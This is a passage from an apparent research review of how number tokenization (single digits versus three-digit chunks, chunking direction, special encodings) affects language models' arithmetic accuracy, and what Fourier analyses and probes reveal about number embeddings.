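GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the operands was a multiple of three, particularly for long numbers. Each length had only 100 problems, which leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points, so Bie and colleagues plotted separate curves for lengths that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 after division by three. The curve for multiples of three lay clearly above the others. They then used a Fourier transform to look for regular cycles in each model's rate of shift errors as length increased. Only the three models with three-digit tokens had a peak at a period of three. The researchers scaled all the spectra to the same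 overall size, so the peaks don't show how many errors the effect causes.

Their explanation is that tokens of mixed length make shift errors more likely. GPT-5 chunks digits from left to right, so its final token has only one or two digits unless the number's length is a multiple of three. The number of tokens can't explain the pattern, because numbers with 31, 32 and 33 digits all take 11 tokens. The mismatch between operands and answer that made GPT-3.5 get the fourth digit wrong can't explain it by itself either, because it occurs when a sum gains a digit, which is about equally common at almost any length.

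It is less clear how a short token would cause a shift. Both operands end in equally short tokens, so the short token doesn't move one operand relative to the other. It may make the pairing of tokens less reliable in some other way, but the experiment doesn't show what the models compute internally.

Models that use single-digit tokens still made shift errors, and tended to make more of them overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce shift errors, and that mixing token lengths may undo some of the benefit. This is plausible, since a 99-digit number has 99 single-digit tokens to keep in order but only 33 three-digit ones. However, all the tested models with single-digit tokens came from Google, and all those with three-digit tokens came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so other differences between the companies' models could explain the gap.

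### Inferring an unpublished tokenizer

Bie and colleagues used Anthropic's and Google's token-counting services to check the unpublished tokenizers of Claude and Gemini. For the Gemini 2.5 models, a d-digit number added d tokens to the count, so each digit must be a separate token. Buckley's entry for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro lists three-digit chunks, so either Google changed its tokenizer between the two versions or the entry was wrong.

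For Claude Opus 4.1, the token count rose by d/3, rounded up, which is again consistent with chunking in either direction. Claude's errors don't determine the direction either, because both directions produce a short token unless the number's length is a multiple of three. Right-to-left chunking only moves that token from the end to the start.

A model that groups digits from the left should make more errors on sums that have more digits than either addend, as GPT-3.5 did, so comparing these with other sums could reveal the grouping direction. *AI-rithmetic* includes plenty of both kinds, but its published results don't separate them.

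Some indirect evidence suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits from the right. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reconstructs Claude's token counts, treats Claude 3 through Opus 4.6 as one tokenizer family. If that is correct, Buckley's evidence that Claude 3 chunks digits from right to left also applies to Opus 4.1, and the period of three would occur under both directions of chunking. *ctok* also groups digits from the right, but according to its documentation this choice doesn't affect the counts, so it is not additional evidence. The tokenizer changed with Opus 4.7, so this may not hold for current Claude models.

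A preference for groups of three could also have causes other than tokens. A model might learn it from the commas in ordinary text, or, if it reasons before answering, might split long numbers into threes in its reasoning. Gemini and Gemma presumably learned from text with the same commas but show no period of three, which suggests that the commas alone are not enough to produce one. The periodicity is better evidence of a tokenizer effect than the preferred shift, because it comes from comparing each model with itself at different lengths, while preferred shifts are compared across models that differ in many other ways.

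When two models with different tokenizers make different kinds of errors, the difference may not come from the tokenizers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models. When Qwen3.5-2B, which uses single-digit tokens, got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random errors would match about 44% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. Llama 3.2 3B, which uses three-digit tokens, stayed at this chance level. But Gemma 4 E2B also matched only 44.0% of the time, even though it uses single-digit tokens like Qwen, so single-digit tokens alone don't produce the pattern.

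Bolton and colleagues also put spaces between the digits of Llama's numbers to force single-digit tokens, but the pattern still did not appear. They caution that Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate to show it, with 25.0% and 28.8% of products correct. But Qwen3.5-2B still showed it on products of two three-digit numbers, where it solved only 26.5% of problems and its wrong hundreds digits matched 91% of the time. Single-digit tokens are therefore not sufficient to produce the pattern. The Llama test can't show whether they are necessary, because the model had not trained on numbers split that way.

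### Why close carries fail

Close carry errors occurred in models with both kinds of tokenizer. Bie and colleagues tested whether these errors are independent, with every close carry having the same probability p of going wrong. If so, a model would get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, it would get 86% of sums with 15 close carries right. Accuracy would keep falling as the numbers got longer, because roughly one column in five is a close carry.

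To test this, they selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They kept the problems that a model had either solved or failed through a close carry error, and set p, the probability of an error at each close carry, to match that model's overall error rate. The independence model predicts that the first error comes after i correct close carries with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. This prediction fit Gemma 3 27B best. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

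This result doesn't rule out an effect of tokenization. The test counts close carries but ignores where they fall within a token. GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors fell almost entirely on the last digit of an output token. If GPT-4o or Claude had the same weakness, the test would average over it. Sorting the errors by position within a three-digit token would be more informative, but Bie and colleagues do not report this.

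In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a possible cause of addition errors that does not depend on multi-digit tokens. They studied Qwen3-4B, which splits numbers into single digits, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the sum of the lower digits as a continuous quantity, then rounds down to get the carry. If the digits to the right of a column are 47 and 48, the quantity is 0.47 + 0.48 = 0.95, which gives no carry. With 52 and 49, it is 1.01, which gives a carry of 1. When the quantity is near a whole number, a little noise in the estimate can change the carry, and Qwen3-4B's errors were concentrated in these cases. For sums of two numbers, a close carry in the sense of *AI-rithmetic* occurs exactly when this quantity is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1.

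Noise should produce different errors from the one-digit carry heuristic that Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann describe. In about half of all close carries, the column's own two digits add up to 9, the only sum for which the carry depends on digits further to the right. In the rest, the digits add up to 8 with a carry coming in, or to 10 without one, so a model that looks one digit ahead has all the information it needs. The heuristic should therefore fail only when the digits add up to 9, while noise could cause errors in all close carries. Bie and colleagues count all close carries together, so their totals can't show which account fits better.

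### Running code and newer models

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution kept its accuracy on long numbers, and it usually wrote a short Python script to calculate the sum. It still made some errors because it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Running code means the model doesn't have to do the addition itself, but it still has to read the operands and write the answer through its tokenizer.

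Newer models can add long numbers without running code. On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave several models 20 sums at each of five lengths, with no instruction to write only the answer. The three strongest ran at high reasoning settings:

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
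| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Nine of Gemini's 13 failures came from running out of its 32,768-token budget. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. One wrong carry could explain a one-digit difference, and shifted digits could explain a difference of hundreds, but Mohsenvand did not classify the errors.

These scores don't show whether the tokenizer still affects direct answers, because a model that reasons can rewrite the operands in convenient groups, as GPT-3.5 did to overcome its left-to-right chunks. Twenty problems per length are also too few to detect occasional errors, since a model that fails 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of a perfect score.

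Long addition can still be difficult for models without reasoning. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-32B, an older open model that uses single-digit tokens, with reasoning mode turned off. When asked for only the sum of two 35-digit numbers, the model was right 26% of the time.

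## Accuracy of models trained with different number tokenizers

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers can train several models from scratch that differ only in their number tokenizer. This is expensive, so the models in these experiments are far smaller than commercial ones, and many are trained only on arithmetic.

### Models that learn only arithmetic

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters, each on a single task. The 0.9-billion-parameter models learned integer addition, decimal addition or integer multiplication on numbers of one to eight digits. They made one pass through a training set with 10 million problems for each length, or fewer where fewer exist. The tokenizers split numbers into chunks of one, two or three digits. They split whole numbers from the right, so the misalignment that hurt GPT-3.5 can't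 explain the results.

The single-digit tokenizer gave the best accuracy on all three tasks, both within the trained lengths and on longer numbers. Two-digit chunks did about as well on integer addition within the trained lengths but much worse on longer numbers. Three-digit chunks did poorly on both.

The accuracy gap between tokenizers narrowed at the largest model size, 3 billion parameters. Models using two-digit chunks matched those using single digits on integer addition, both within and beyond the lengths used in training. Models using three-digit chunks improved too but were still the least accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to model size. However, the 3-billion-parameter models were trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, so their training data also contained several times as many problems and much longer ones. Either difference could have helped the models with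 larger chunks.

Yang and colleagues also tried randomized tokenizers, which cut each number into chunks of random length up to a maximum of two or three digits. In the 0.9-billion-parameter models, random chunks did better than fixed chunks with the same maximum on numbers longer than those in training. Within the trained lengths, randomness helped with a maximum of three digits and hurt slightly with a maximum of two. It may have helped the three-digit tokenizer because random chunks are often shorter, and shorter chunks are easier to learn. Neither randomized tokenizer did as well as single-digit tokenization.

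Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, tested a much wider range of dataset and model sizes. They used five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained each on between 8,192 and 524,288 addition or multiplication problems. Operands had one to ten digits, with every pairing of lengths about equally common. They bypassed the tokenizer and wrote the numbers directly in base 10, 100 or 1000, which is equivalent to splitting them from right to left into chunks of one, two or three digits.

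Models trained from random weights needed less data to reach a given accuracy with base 10 than with base 100 or 1000, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. On addition, all three bases approached a ceiling once there was enough data. On multiplication, the advantage of base 10 grew with more data, but no base came close to solving the task. One 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the largest set solved 90.9% of sums of two ten-digit numbers but only 1.8% of products of two three-digit numbers. Zhou and colleagues therefore ranked the bases on multiplication by how closely the models' answers resembled the correct ones, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

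They also caution that they did not search thoroughly for the best training settings for each configuration, and that some runs were unstable. A base that looks worse may have needed a different learning rate.

### Why larger chunks are harder to learn

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of base 10 to how often each token appears in training. In their smallest training set, each of the ten digits appears in the answers about 5,900 times on average, while each of the thousand possible three-digit chunks appears about 22 times. Pairs of chunks, which the model has to add, are even scarcer. Even the largest addition set contains about 870,000 aligned pairs, counting repeats, but a million different pairs are possible.

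Scarce data can't be the full explanation, though, because models using three-digit chunks also did poorly when data was plentiful. Yang and colleagues' training set had 10 million problems for each of the longer lengths. If the operands resembled those in their test problems, each possible pair of final chunks appeared about 30 times in the six- to eight-digit problems alone.

Baeumel and colleagues repeated their training examples even more often. Their four-layer models learned to add numbers of up to three digits. Each model processed 51.2 million examples, but only about 500,000 pairs of such numbers have a sum below 1,000, so the average pair appeared at least 100 times. The researchers also varied the operands' tokens independently of the answer's, which an ordinary tokenizer does not allow. The table gives the mean accuracy of the five best checkpoints for each combination.

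| Operands | Answer | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token each | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how the answer is tokenized, because this determines how much of the answer the model must compute in one pass and how specific its corrections are. Their learning curves over ten random seeds support this. Models that wrote the answer in single digits learned quickly and reliably however the operands were tokenized, while models that wrote it as one token did not.

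The tokens used for the answer may determine how reliably training succeeds, but the best checkpoints were much less accurate only when both the operands and the answer used whole-number tokens. Splitting only the operands into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, and splitting only the answer raised it about as much. The comparison somewhat favors single digits because these models wrote numbers with the last digit first, so a model that writes one digit at a time does not have to look ahead for carries.

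### Numbers longer than those in training

Yang and colleagues found that single-digit tokens did best on longer numbers, but larger chunks can have an accidental advantage there. Zhou and colleagues trained on operands of at most ten digits. In base 1000, a ten-digit number takes four tokens, and so do eleven- and twelve-digit numbers. A fine-tuned base-1000 model was right about 90% of the time when adding an eleven-digit number to one with up to eight digits, but its accuracy fell to zero once an operand needed a fifth token.

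In base 10, each additional digit adds a token, so errors start at eleven digits. Given 83186863480 + 3, a fine-tuned model answered 8318686351. It had dropped the operand's last digit and added 3 to the remaining ten-digit number. Models trained from scratch had more trouble aligning the digits. Both kinds of model seem to have learned a procedure tied to the token positions in their training data, and chunk size changes how many digits those positions cover.

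### Models trained on ordinary text

Language models don't usually learn arithmetic from millions of prepared problems. Hugging Face tested whether the ranking holds for models that train on a mixture of web pages, mathematics and code. It trained models with about 1.45 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, then gave them arithmetic problems with five solved examples. Accuracy is an average over the four operations and over whole numbers and decimals:

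| Digits | Irregular | Three-digit, left to right | Three-digit, right to left | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Models with single-digit tokens had a clear lead in accuracy on operands of three or more digits. Models with right-to-left chunks were slightly ahead on two-digit operands, which is unsurprising because each operand is then a single token and sums of such small numbers occur often in text.

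The evidence for right-to-left over left-to-right chunks is weaker. Hugging Face trained three more models from different random seeds to measure chance variation, and judged most of the improvements significant, except in multiplication. But scores differ by three points even on one-digit problems, which the two methods treat almost identically, and the gains on longer numbers are two to four points. Those gains are larger relative to the low scores on longer numbers, and they agree with the results of re-splitting numbers for trained models, but this experiment alone would not establish that right-to-left chunks are better.

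The other comparisons vary more than number tokenization, because Hugging Face used the complete tokenizers of GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, which also split words differently and have vocabularies of different sizes. A larger vocabulary needs more embedding parameters, so Hugging Face removed layers to keep the total constant. The models with Llama 3's tokenizer, which has the largest vocabulary of the three, therefore had fewer layers. Three-digit chunks don't themselves cause this disadvantage, since they require only 1,110 tokens. The two chunk directions share a vocabulary and a layer count, so theirs is the cleanest comparison in the table.

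Forcing the irregular tokenizer to group digits from right to left did not consistently improve accuracy, perhaps because the tokenizer still splits some of the groups further. Accuracy differed less between tokenizers on MAWPS and SVAMP, two sets of simple word problems, than on bare arithmetic, but the irregular tokenizers generally had the lowest accuracy on the word problems too.

*TokEval* also reports pretraining experiments that varied only the tokenizer's training text, digit pattern or algorithm. Measures of how a tokenizer handles structure, such as whether token boundaries fall at consistent place values, correlated with task accuracy. Information-theoretic measures were better predictors of how well the models modeled text, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.80. A tokenizer that works well for text in general may therefore not work well for numbers.

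A better number tokenizer does not seem to improve reasoning in general. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports scores for the fourteen TokSuite models, which were built to differ in tokenizer, on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, few of which involve arithmetic. The model with GPT-2's irregular tokenizer scored highest, at 24.3%. The models with the tokenizers of Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into single digits, scored slightly lower, at 22.4% and 21.2%.

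### What counts as equal training

The studies above hold different things constant, because tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens from the same text. For example, a sum of two eight-digit numbers with an eight-digit answer, including the plus and equals signs, takes 26 tokens when each digit is a separate token but only 11 when digits are grouped into chunks of up to three.

If two models train on the same sums, the single-digit model processes about 2.4 times as many tokens as the three-digit model. It also uses about 2.4 times the compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, and it gets a training signal from eight tokens per answer instead of three. If the models instead train on the same number of tokens, they use about the same compute, but the three-digit model sees about 2.4 times as many sums. The imbalance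 is much smaller in ordinary text, because most tokens are not numbers.

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) provide the comparison that the arithmetic-only studies lack. For every tokenizer, they trained models with 117 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens each.

| Study | Model size | Training material | Held equal | Who gets more |
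|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.1 to 3 billion | Arithmetic | Problems | Single digits: more tokens and compute |
| Zhou and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion | Arithmetic | Problems | Single digits: more tokens and compute |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Four layers | Addition | Problems | Single digits: more tokens and compute |
| Hugging Face | 1.45 billion | Web, mathematics, code | Parameters and tokens | Three-digit chunks: slightly more text |
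| Kreitner and colleagues | 117 million | Arithmetic, or arithmetic and text | Tokens | Three-digit chunks: more problems |

In one set of experiments, Kreitner and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, using integers and decimals with up to 15 significant digits. An average multiplication problem took 49.7 tokens with single-digit tokens and 31.5 with three-digit chunks, so the three-digit model saw about 1.6 times as many problems for the same token budget. The score is roughly the share of the 15 digits that are correct before the first error. The single-digit model scored 96.4% on multiplication and 77.3% on division, while the three-digit model scored 56.4% on both. Because the budgets were equal, the single-digit model's advantage on these tasks can't come from extra training compute.

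Both models scored at least 99.9% on addition, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that accuracy on addition approaches a ceiling in all bases. Chunk size affects how much training a model needs to learn addition, but with enough training it can learn it either way. The model with three-digit chunks scored slightly higher on one task, computing the mean of a list of numbers, at 97.6% against 96.5%.

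The size of the multiplication gap depends on the training method. Kreitner and colleagues used a curriculum, starting with easy problems and adding harder ones as the model improved. Among models that learned several arithmetic tasks and text together, the single-digit model outscored the three-digit model on multiplication by 44 points with the curriculum and by less than 15 without it. The curriculum raised the single-digit model's score by 41 points and the three-digit model's by 11. Experiments that present problems in random order may therefore underestimate how accurate single-digit tokenization can be.

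Two-digit chunks caught up with single digits in Yang and colleagues' largest model but not in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which went up to 12 billion parameters. Both studies gave every tokenizer the same problems, so matching the problems doesn't explain the difference. A likelier cause is the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues used at most about half a million problems per model, while Yang and colleagues used 10 million for most lengths.

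None of these studies equalized the compute used per answer. In Kreitner and colleagues' models, answers to multiplication problems averaged 17.7 tokens with single digits and 10.3 with three-digit chunks. A developer could use the saved compute for a larger model or more reasoning before the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that companies use multi-digit tokens because of cost and speed, even though single digits are easier to learn from.

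Training a model for every candidate also takes so much compute that researchers can compare only a limited number of tokenizers. *You Only Train Once* proposes training one model on a merged vocabulary while sampling different ways of splitting numbers and gradually favoring those that work well. It reports finding good number tokenizers with much less compute. However, the candidates share one set of weights, so the winner may be the split that works best with shared weights, which is not necessarily the one that would work best in a model trained with that split alone.

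### Changing the tokenizer of an existing model

Developers may want to change a trained model's number tokenizer without retraining from scratch. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiments with Pythia models already trained on ordinary text, where Pythia's tokenizer often groups several digits into one token. After fine-tuning, the three bases performed about equally on addition, but base 10 kept an advantage on multiplication. The earlier training on multi-digit tokens seems to have made up for part of those tokens' disadvantage.

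Yang and colleagues had less success with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning the model with its own tokenizer improved it on many number tasks, but changing the tokenizer during fine-tuning substantially reduced its performance. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because they compared three altered models with each other, while Yang and colleagues compared an altered model with one that kept its tokenizer. Yang and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may limit how well a model can adapt to a new number tokenization.

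An appendix by Zhou and colleagues shows that comparing finished models can be misleading. It gives multiplication results for two models, identified only as having single-digit or multi-digit tokens. The single-digit model did better on word problems. With three-digit operands, for example, it solved 22.4% of one type, while the multi-digit model solved 8.1%. But when the question was just the multiplication, the multi-digit model solved 79.0% and the single-digit model 30.7%, which contradicts the appendix's conclusion that the single-digit model was consistently better. Since the models may differ in other ways, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of tokenizers.

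*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested three more ambitious alternatives to standard BPE:

- **Re-chunking by distillation.** A model with a new digit split learns to imitate the original model. The two models' tokens don't match, so this kind of training compares the probabilities they give to longer stretches of the same text.
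- **Special number encodings.** A single special token stands for the number's whole text, and its embedding carries the value.
- **Byte-level models.** These have no learned vocabulary and process text one byte at a time. Every digit is one byte, so for numbers they work like a single-digit tokenizer.

The evaluation included problems with explicit and implicit calculations. It also measured general language ability, because a gain in arithmetic is of little use if the model gets worse at everything else. None of the three alternatives beat the BPE baseline on the combination of arithmetic and language ability, so none moved the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between the two.

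This result is consistent with the experiments in which single digits did best. Those experiments trained models from scratch and mostly measured only arithmetic, while distillation has to preserve what a model already knows. BPE also doesn't determine how numbers are split, and Qwen uses it with single-digit numbers. The result is therefore evidence against replacing BPE with these alternatives in their current form, but it doesn't show whether single digits work better than three-digit chunks.

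### One token for any number

Special number encodings avoid the choice of chunk size by turning every number into one token and using a formula to encode the number's value in that token's embedding. In xVal, the formula multiplies a learned vector by the number. Normalization inside a language model would distort large values, so xVal has to scale all numbers into the range from −5 to 5, which loses most of their precision.

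FoNE uses waves with different periods. For each period T, it stores the sine and cosine of 2πx/T, with periods such as 10, 100 and 1000. The wave with period 10 gives the last digit, and longer periods give the higher ones. Addition is simple in this form because the angles add:

```
e^(2πi(x+y)/T) = e^(2πix/T) · e^(2πiy/T)
```

Adding numbers encoded as waves requires no separate carry step. Kreitner and colleagues argue that to multiply them, a network must first recover the digits, then multiply them and carry, and finally convert the result back into waves.

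Their own method, BitTokens, stores the 64 bits with which computers normally represent decimal numbers, along with the bits of the number's reciprocal, which help with division. The following table gives exact accuracy for models that learned several arithmetic tasks and text together:

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit chunks | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
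| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

The main drawback of BitTokens is that the model must compute the entire answer in one forward pass. When each model learned a single task, BitTokens scored 53.4% on calculating the mean of a list, while single digits and three-digit chunks scored over 96%. Calculating a mean takes several steps, and a model that writes its answer in pieces can spread them over several passes. BitTokens also holds only 15 to 17 significant digits, too few to represent most 20-digit sums exactly. It needs a program to find numbers in the text, a separate output layer to write them, and some way to choose the right format and precision. Kreitner and colleagues tested it only in small models.

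Dutulescu and colleagues compromise by keeping the ordinary digit tokens and adding a token before each number, with an embedding computed from the number's value. The model can still use the digits for exact calculation and write its answer one token at a time. When the model generates a number, the value isn't available yet, so the model has to predict the extra token's embedding. Training it to do this takes two forward passes per step, which doubles the compute needed for training.

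### The ranking for direct answers

Among ordinary tokenizers, the evidence best supports single-digit tokenization as the most accurate when a model must answer without intermediate reasoning. Single digits beat three-digit chunks on multiplication both with problems matched, in Yang and colleagues' models with 0.9 billion parameters, and with tokens matched, in Kreitner and colleagues' models with 117 million. Zhou and colleagues' results extend this to models with 12 billion parameters, but only for small training sets and partly correct answers. On addition, single digits need less training, but the difference in accuracy nearly disappears with enough training.

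A well-trained model with 3 billion parameters can add as accurately with two-digit chunks as with single digits. With three-digit chunks, splitting numbers from right to left probably makes addition more accurate than splitting from left to right, since controlled training and re-splitting experiments agree on this. Right-to-left chunks showed no such advantage on multiplication. Irregular tokenizers came last in Hugging Face's comparison, though only by about a point on numbers of three or more digits, and the GPT-2 tokenizer's treatment of words may have contributed to this result.

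No published experiment has trained models of current commercial size that differ only in how they split numbers. Results from smaller models don't clearly show what would happen at that size, because the accuracy gap between chunk sizes narrowed in Yang and colleagues' largest model but persisted in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

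## What number embeddings and hidden states encode

Researchers examine the embeddings of number tokens and the hidden states computed from them to learn how a model represents the numbers it adds, which accuracy scores don't reveal. In many models, these vectors vary in regular cycles as numbers increase, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Some researchers consider this pattern nearly universal, but most of their evidence comes from models with a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. A model with single-digit tokens has only ten number embeddings, so it must represent larger numbers elsewhere.

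### How a Fourier transform finds periods

A Fourier transform measures how closely one entry of the number embeddings, listed in numerical order, follows waves of different periods. For example, the entry might be 1 for the even numbers from 0 to 9 and −1 for the odd ones. A wave with period 2 also alternates between 1 and −1, so multiplying the two at each number gives ten products of 1, which add up to 10. With a wave of period 5, the products add up to 0. The transform therefore has a spike at period 2 and is zero at period 5.

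For N numbers with embeddings e(n), the general formula is:

```
F_T = (1/√N) · sum over n of e(n) · (cos(2πn/T) − i · sin(2πn/T))
```

A cosine and a sine together detect a wave wherever its peaks fall. The power at period T is the squared magnitude of F_T, summed over all entries of the embedding.

An embedding entry that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers. Apart from its average, all its Fourier power lies at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. We would therefore expect spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2 if embeddings reflected the last digit.

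Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu and two colleagues reported these spikes in 2024 in many transformers, the standard type of language model. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who trained Pythia models in different bases.) In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues later found the spikes in every pretrained system they examined, including non-transformer models and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, that give each word a fixed vector.

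A spike is a property of the whole list of embeddings. To test whether an individual embedding reveals a remainder, researchers train a probe. For division by 10, a linear probe computes ten weighted sums of the embedding's entries, one for each remainder, and picks the remainder with the largest sum. Fu and colleagues trained such probes on nine tenths of the numbers and tested them on the rest, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing embeddings. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect probe:

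```
κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)
```

For T = 10, a probe that is right 87% of the time has a κ of about 86%.

### Spikes without readable remainders

Even the counts of each number in text have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. People use round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise at multiples of ten. But a probe given only a number's count predicted its last digit no better than chance.

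Fu and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. Sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T. Between-class scatter measures how far the average embeddings of the classes lie from the overall average. Within-class scatter measures how far the embeddings in a class lie from that class's own average. A linear probe works well when the classes are far apart compared with their spread, but the power at period T reflects only the distance between them:

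```
between-class scatter = Φ_T / N
```

Here Φ_T is the total power at the periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on, up to T/(T − 1).

To show that a large Φ_T can be useless to a probe, they constructed embeddings with a single entry:

```
e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · floor(n/T)
```

For T = 10, n mod 10 is the last digit, and floor(n/10) is the number without its last digit. The constant A sets the between-class scatter and B sets the within-class scatter. With A = 1, three numbers get these embeddings:

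| Number | B = 0.001 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 329 | 9.032 | 41 |
| 347 | 7.034 | 41 |
| 410 | 0.041 | 41 |

When B is 0.001, every number ending in 7 has a value between 7 and 7.1, so a linear probe can identify all the last digits. When B is 1, ten numbers share the value 41, one for each last digit, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. The best possible accuracy at identifying the last digits of the numbers 0 to 999 is then 10.9%. Yet Φ_10 is 8,250 in both cases because it depends only on A. The spike is also clear when B is 1, with about 100 times as much power at period 10 as at neighboring periods.

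The theorem generalizes this case. For any T and any amount of power, there is a set of embeddings with that much power on which every linear classifier performs within a tiny margin of chance.

The theorem also states the converse, that without power at these periods no linear probe can beat chance. This is slightly too strong. Suppose the embeddings of 0 to 7 are −3, 3, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1. The even numbers and the odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2, but a linear probe that labels positive values as even is right for six of the eight numbers. The converse does hold for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues trained, because its best fit ignores the embeddings when all class averages are equal.

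Real embeddings have many entries, so the direction of the scatter also matters. A probe can ignore a direction in which the classes spread widely if they differ in another. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the within-class scatter obscured the signal. Probes on the LSTM's embeddings performed at chance, while those on the transformer's reached 96% for division by 2 and 85% for division by 10.

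The LSTM was smaller than the transformer and was trained with a different optimizer, but neither difference seems to be the main cause. With the LSTM's optimizer, the transformer still reached 72% for division by 10. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM to 39%.

They also retrained the transformer on altered text. In one version, they replaced every number token with a random one while keeping each number as common as before. The spikes remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. In another, they replaced each text's numbers with a sequence from elsewhere, which preserved typical orders of numbers but broke their connection to the surrounding words. The probe score for division by 10 fell from 85% to 29%. When each prediction could use only the preceding token, the score was 41%. Uneven frequencies are enough to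 produce spikes, but a model learns readable last digits from the contexts in which numbers appear.

When fine-tuned on six- and nine-digit addition, the model trained on normal text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. The first model's readable remainders may have helped, but the second model had also missed everything else about numbers that can be learned from text.

### Remainders in large pretrained models

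Fu and colleagues also probed the embeddings of published models, with these results:

| Model | Single-token numbers from 0 to 999 | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 3 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 34.3% | −7.1% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 877 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | −10.2% |
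| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% |

GPT-2's number vocabulary has gaps, but the last digits of the remaining numbers could still be recovered from their embeddings. Mod-10 separability therefore does not require a regular number vocabulary.

The last digit determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, so high scores on these could reflect only knowledge of how numbers are written. Division by 3 is a harder test because the remainder depends on all the digits. GPT-2's embeddings failed this test, while Llama 3 8B's scored almost perfectly. Only DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, did well on division by 7.

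### Exact values and the universality claim

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to read a number's exact value from its embedding. Their probe gives every number a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values, learns to match embeddings to these patterns, and picks the number whose pattern fits best. It can pick numbers that were left out of its training data. An ordinary classifier can't, because each number has only one embedding, so leaving a number out removes the only example of that answer.

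The probe was almost always right for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so the probe was not creating the structure it found.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, and the probe did poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong on numbers below 1,000, so accurate arithmetic on small numbers doesn't require embeddings of this form. Kadlčík and colleagues examined only the embeddings, and later layers might still produce the wave pattern.

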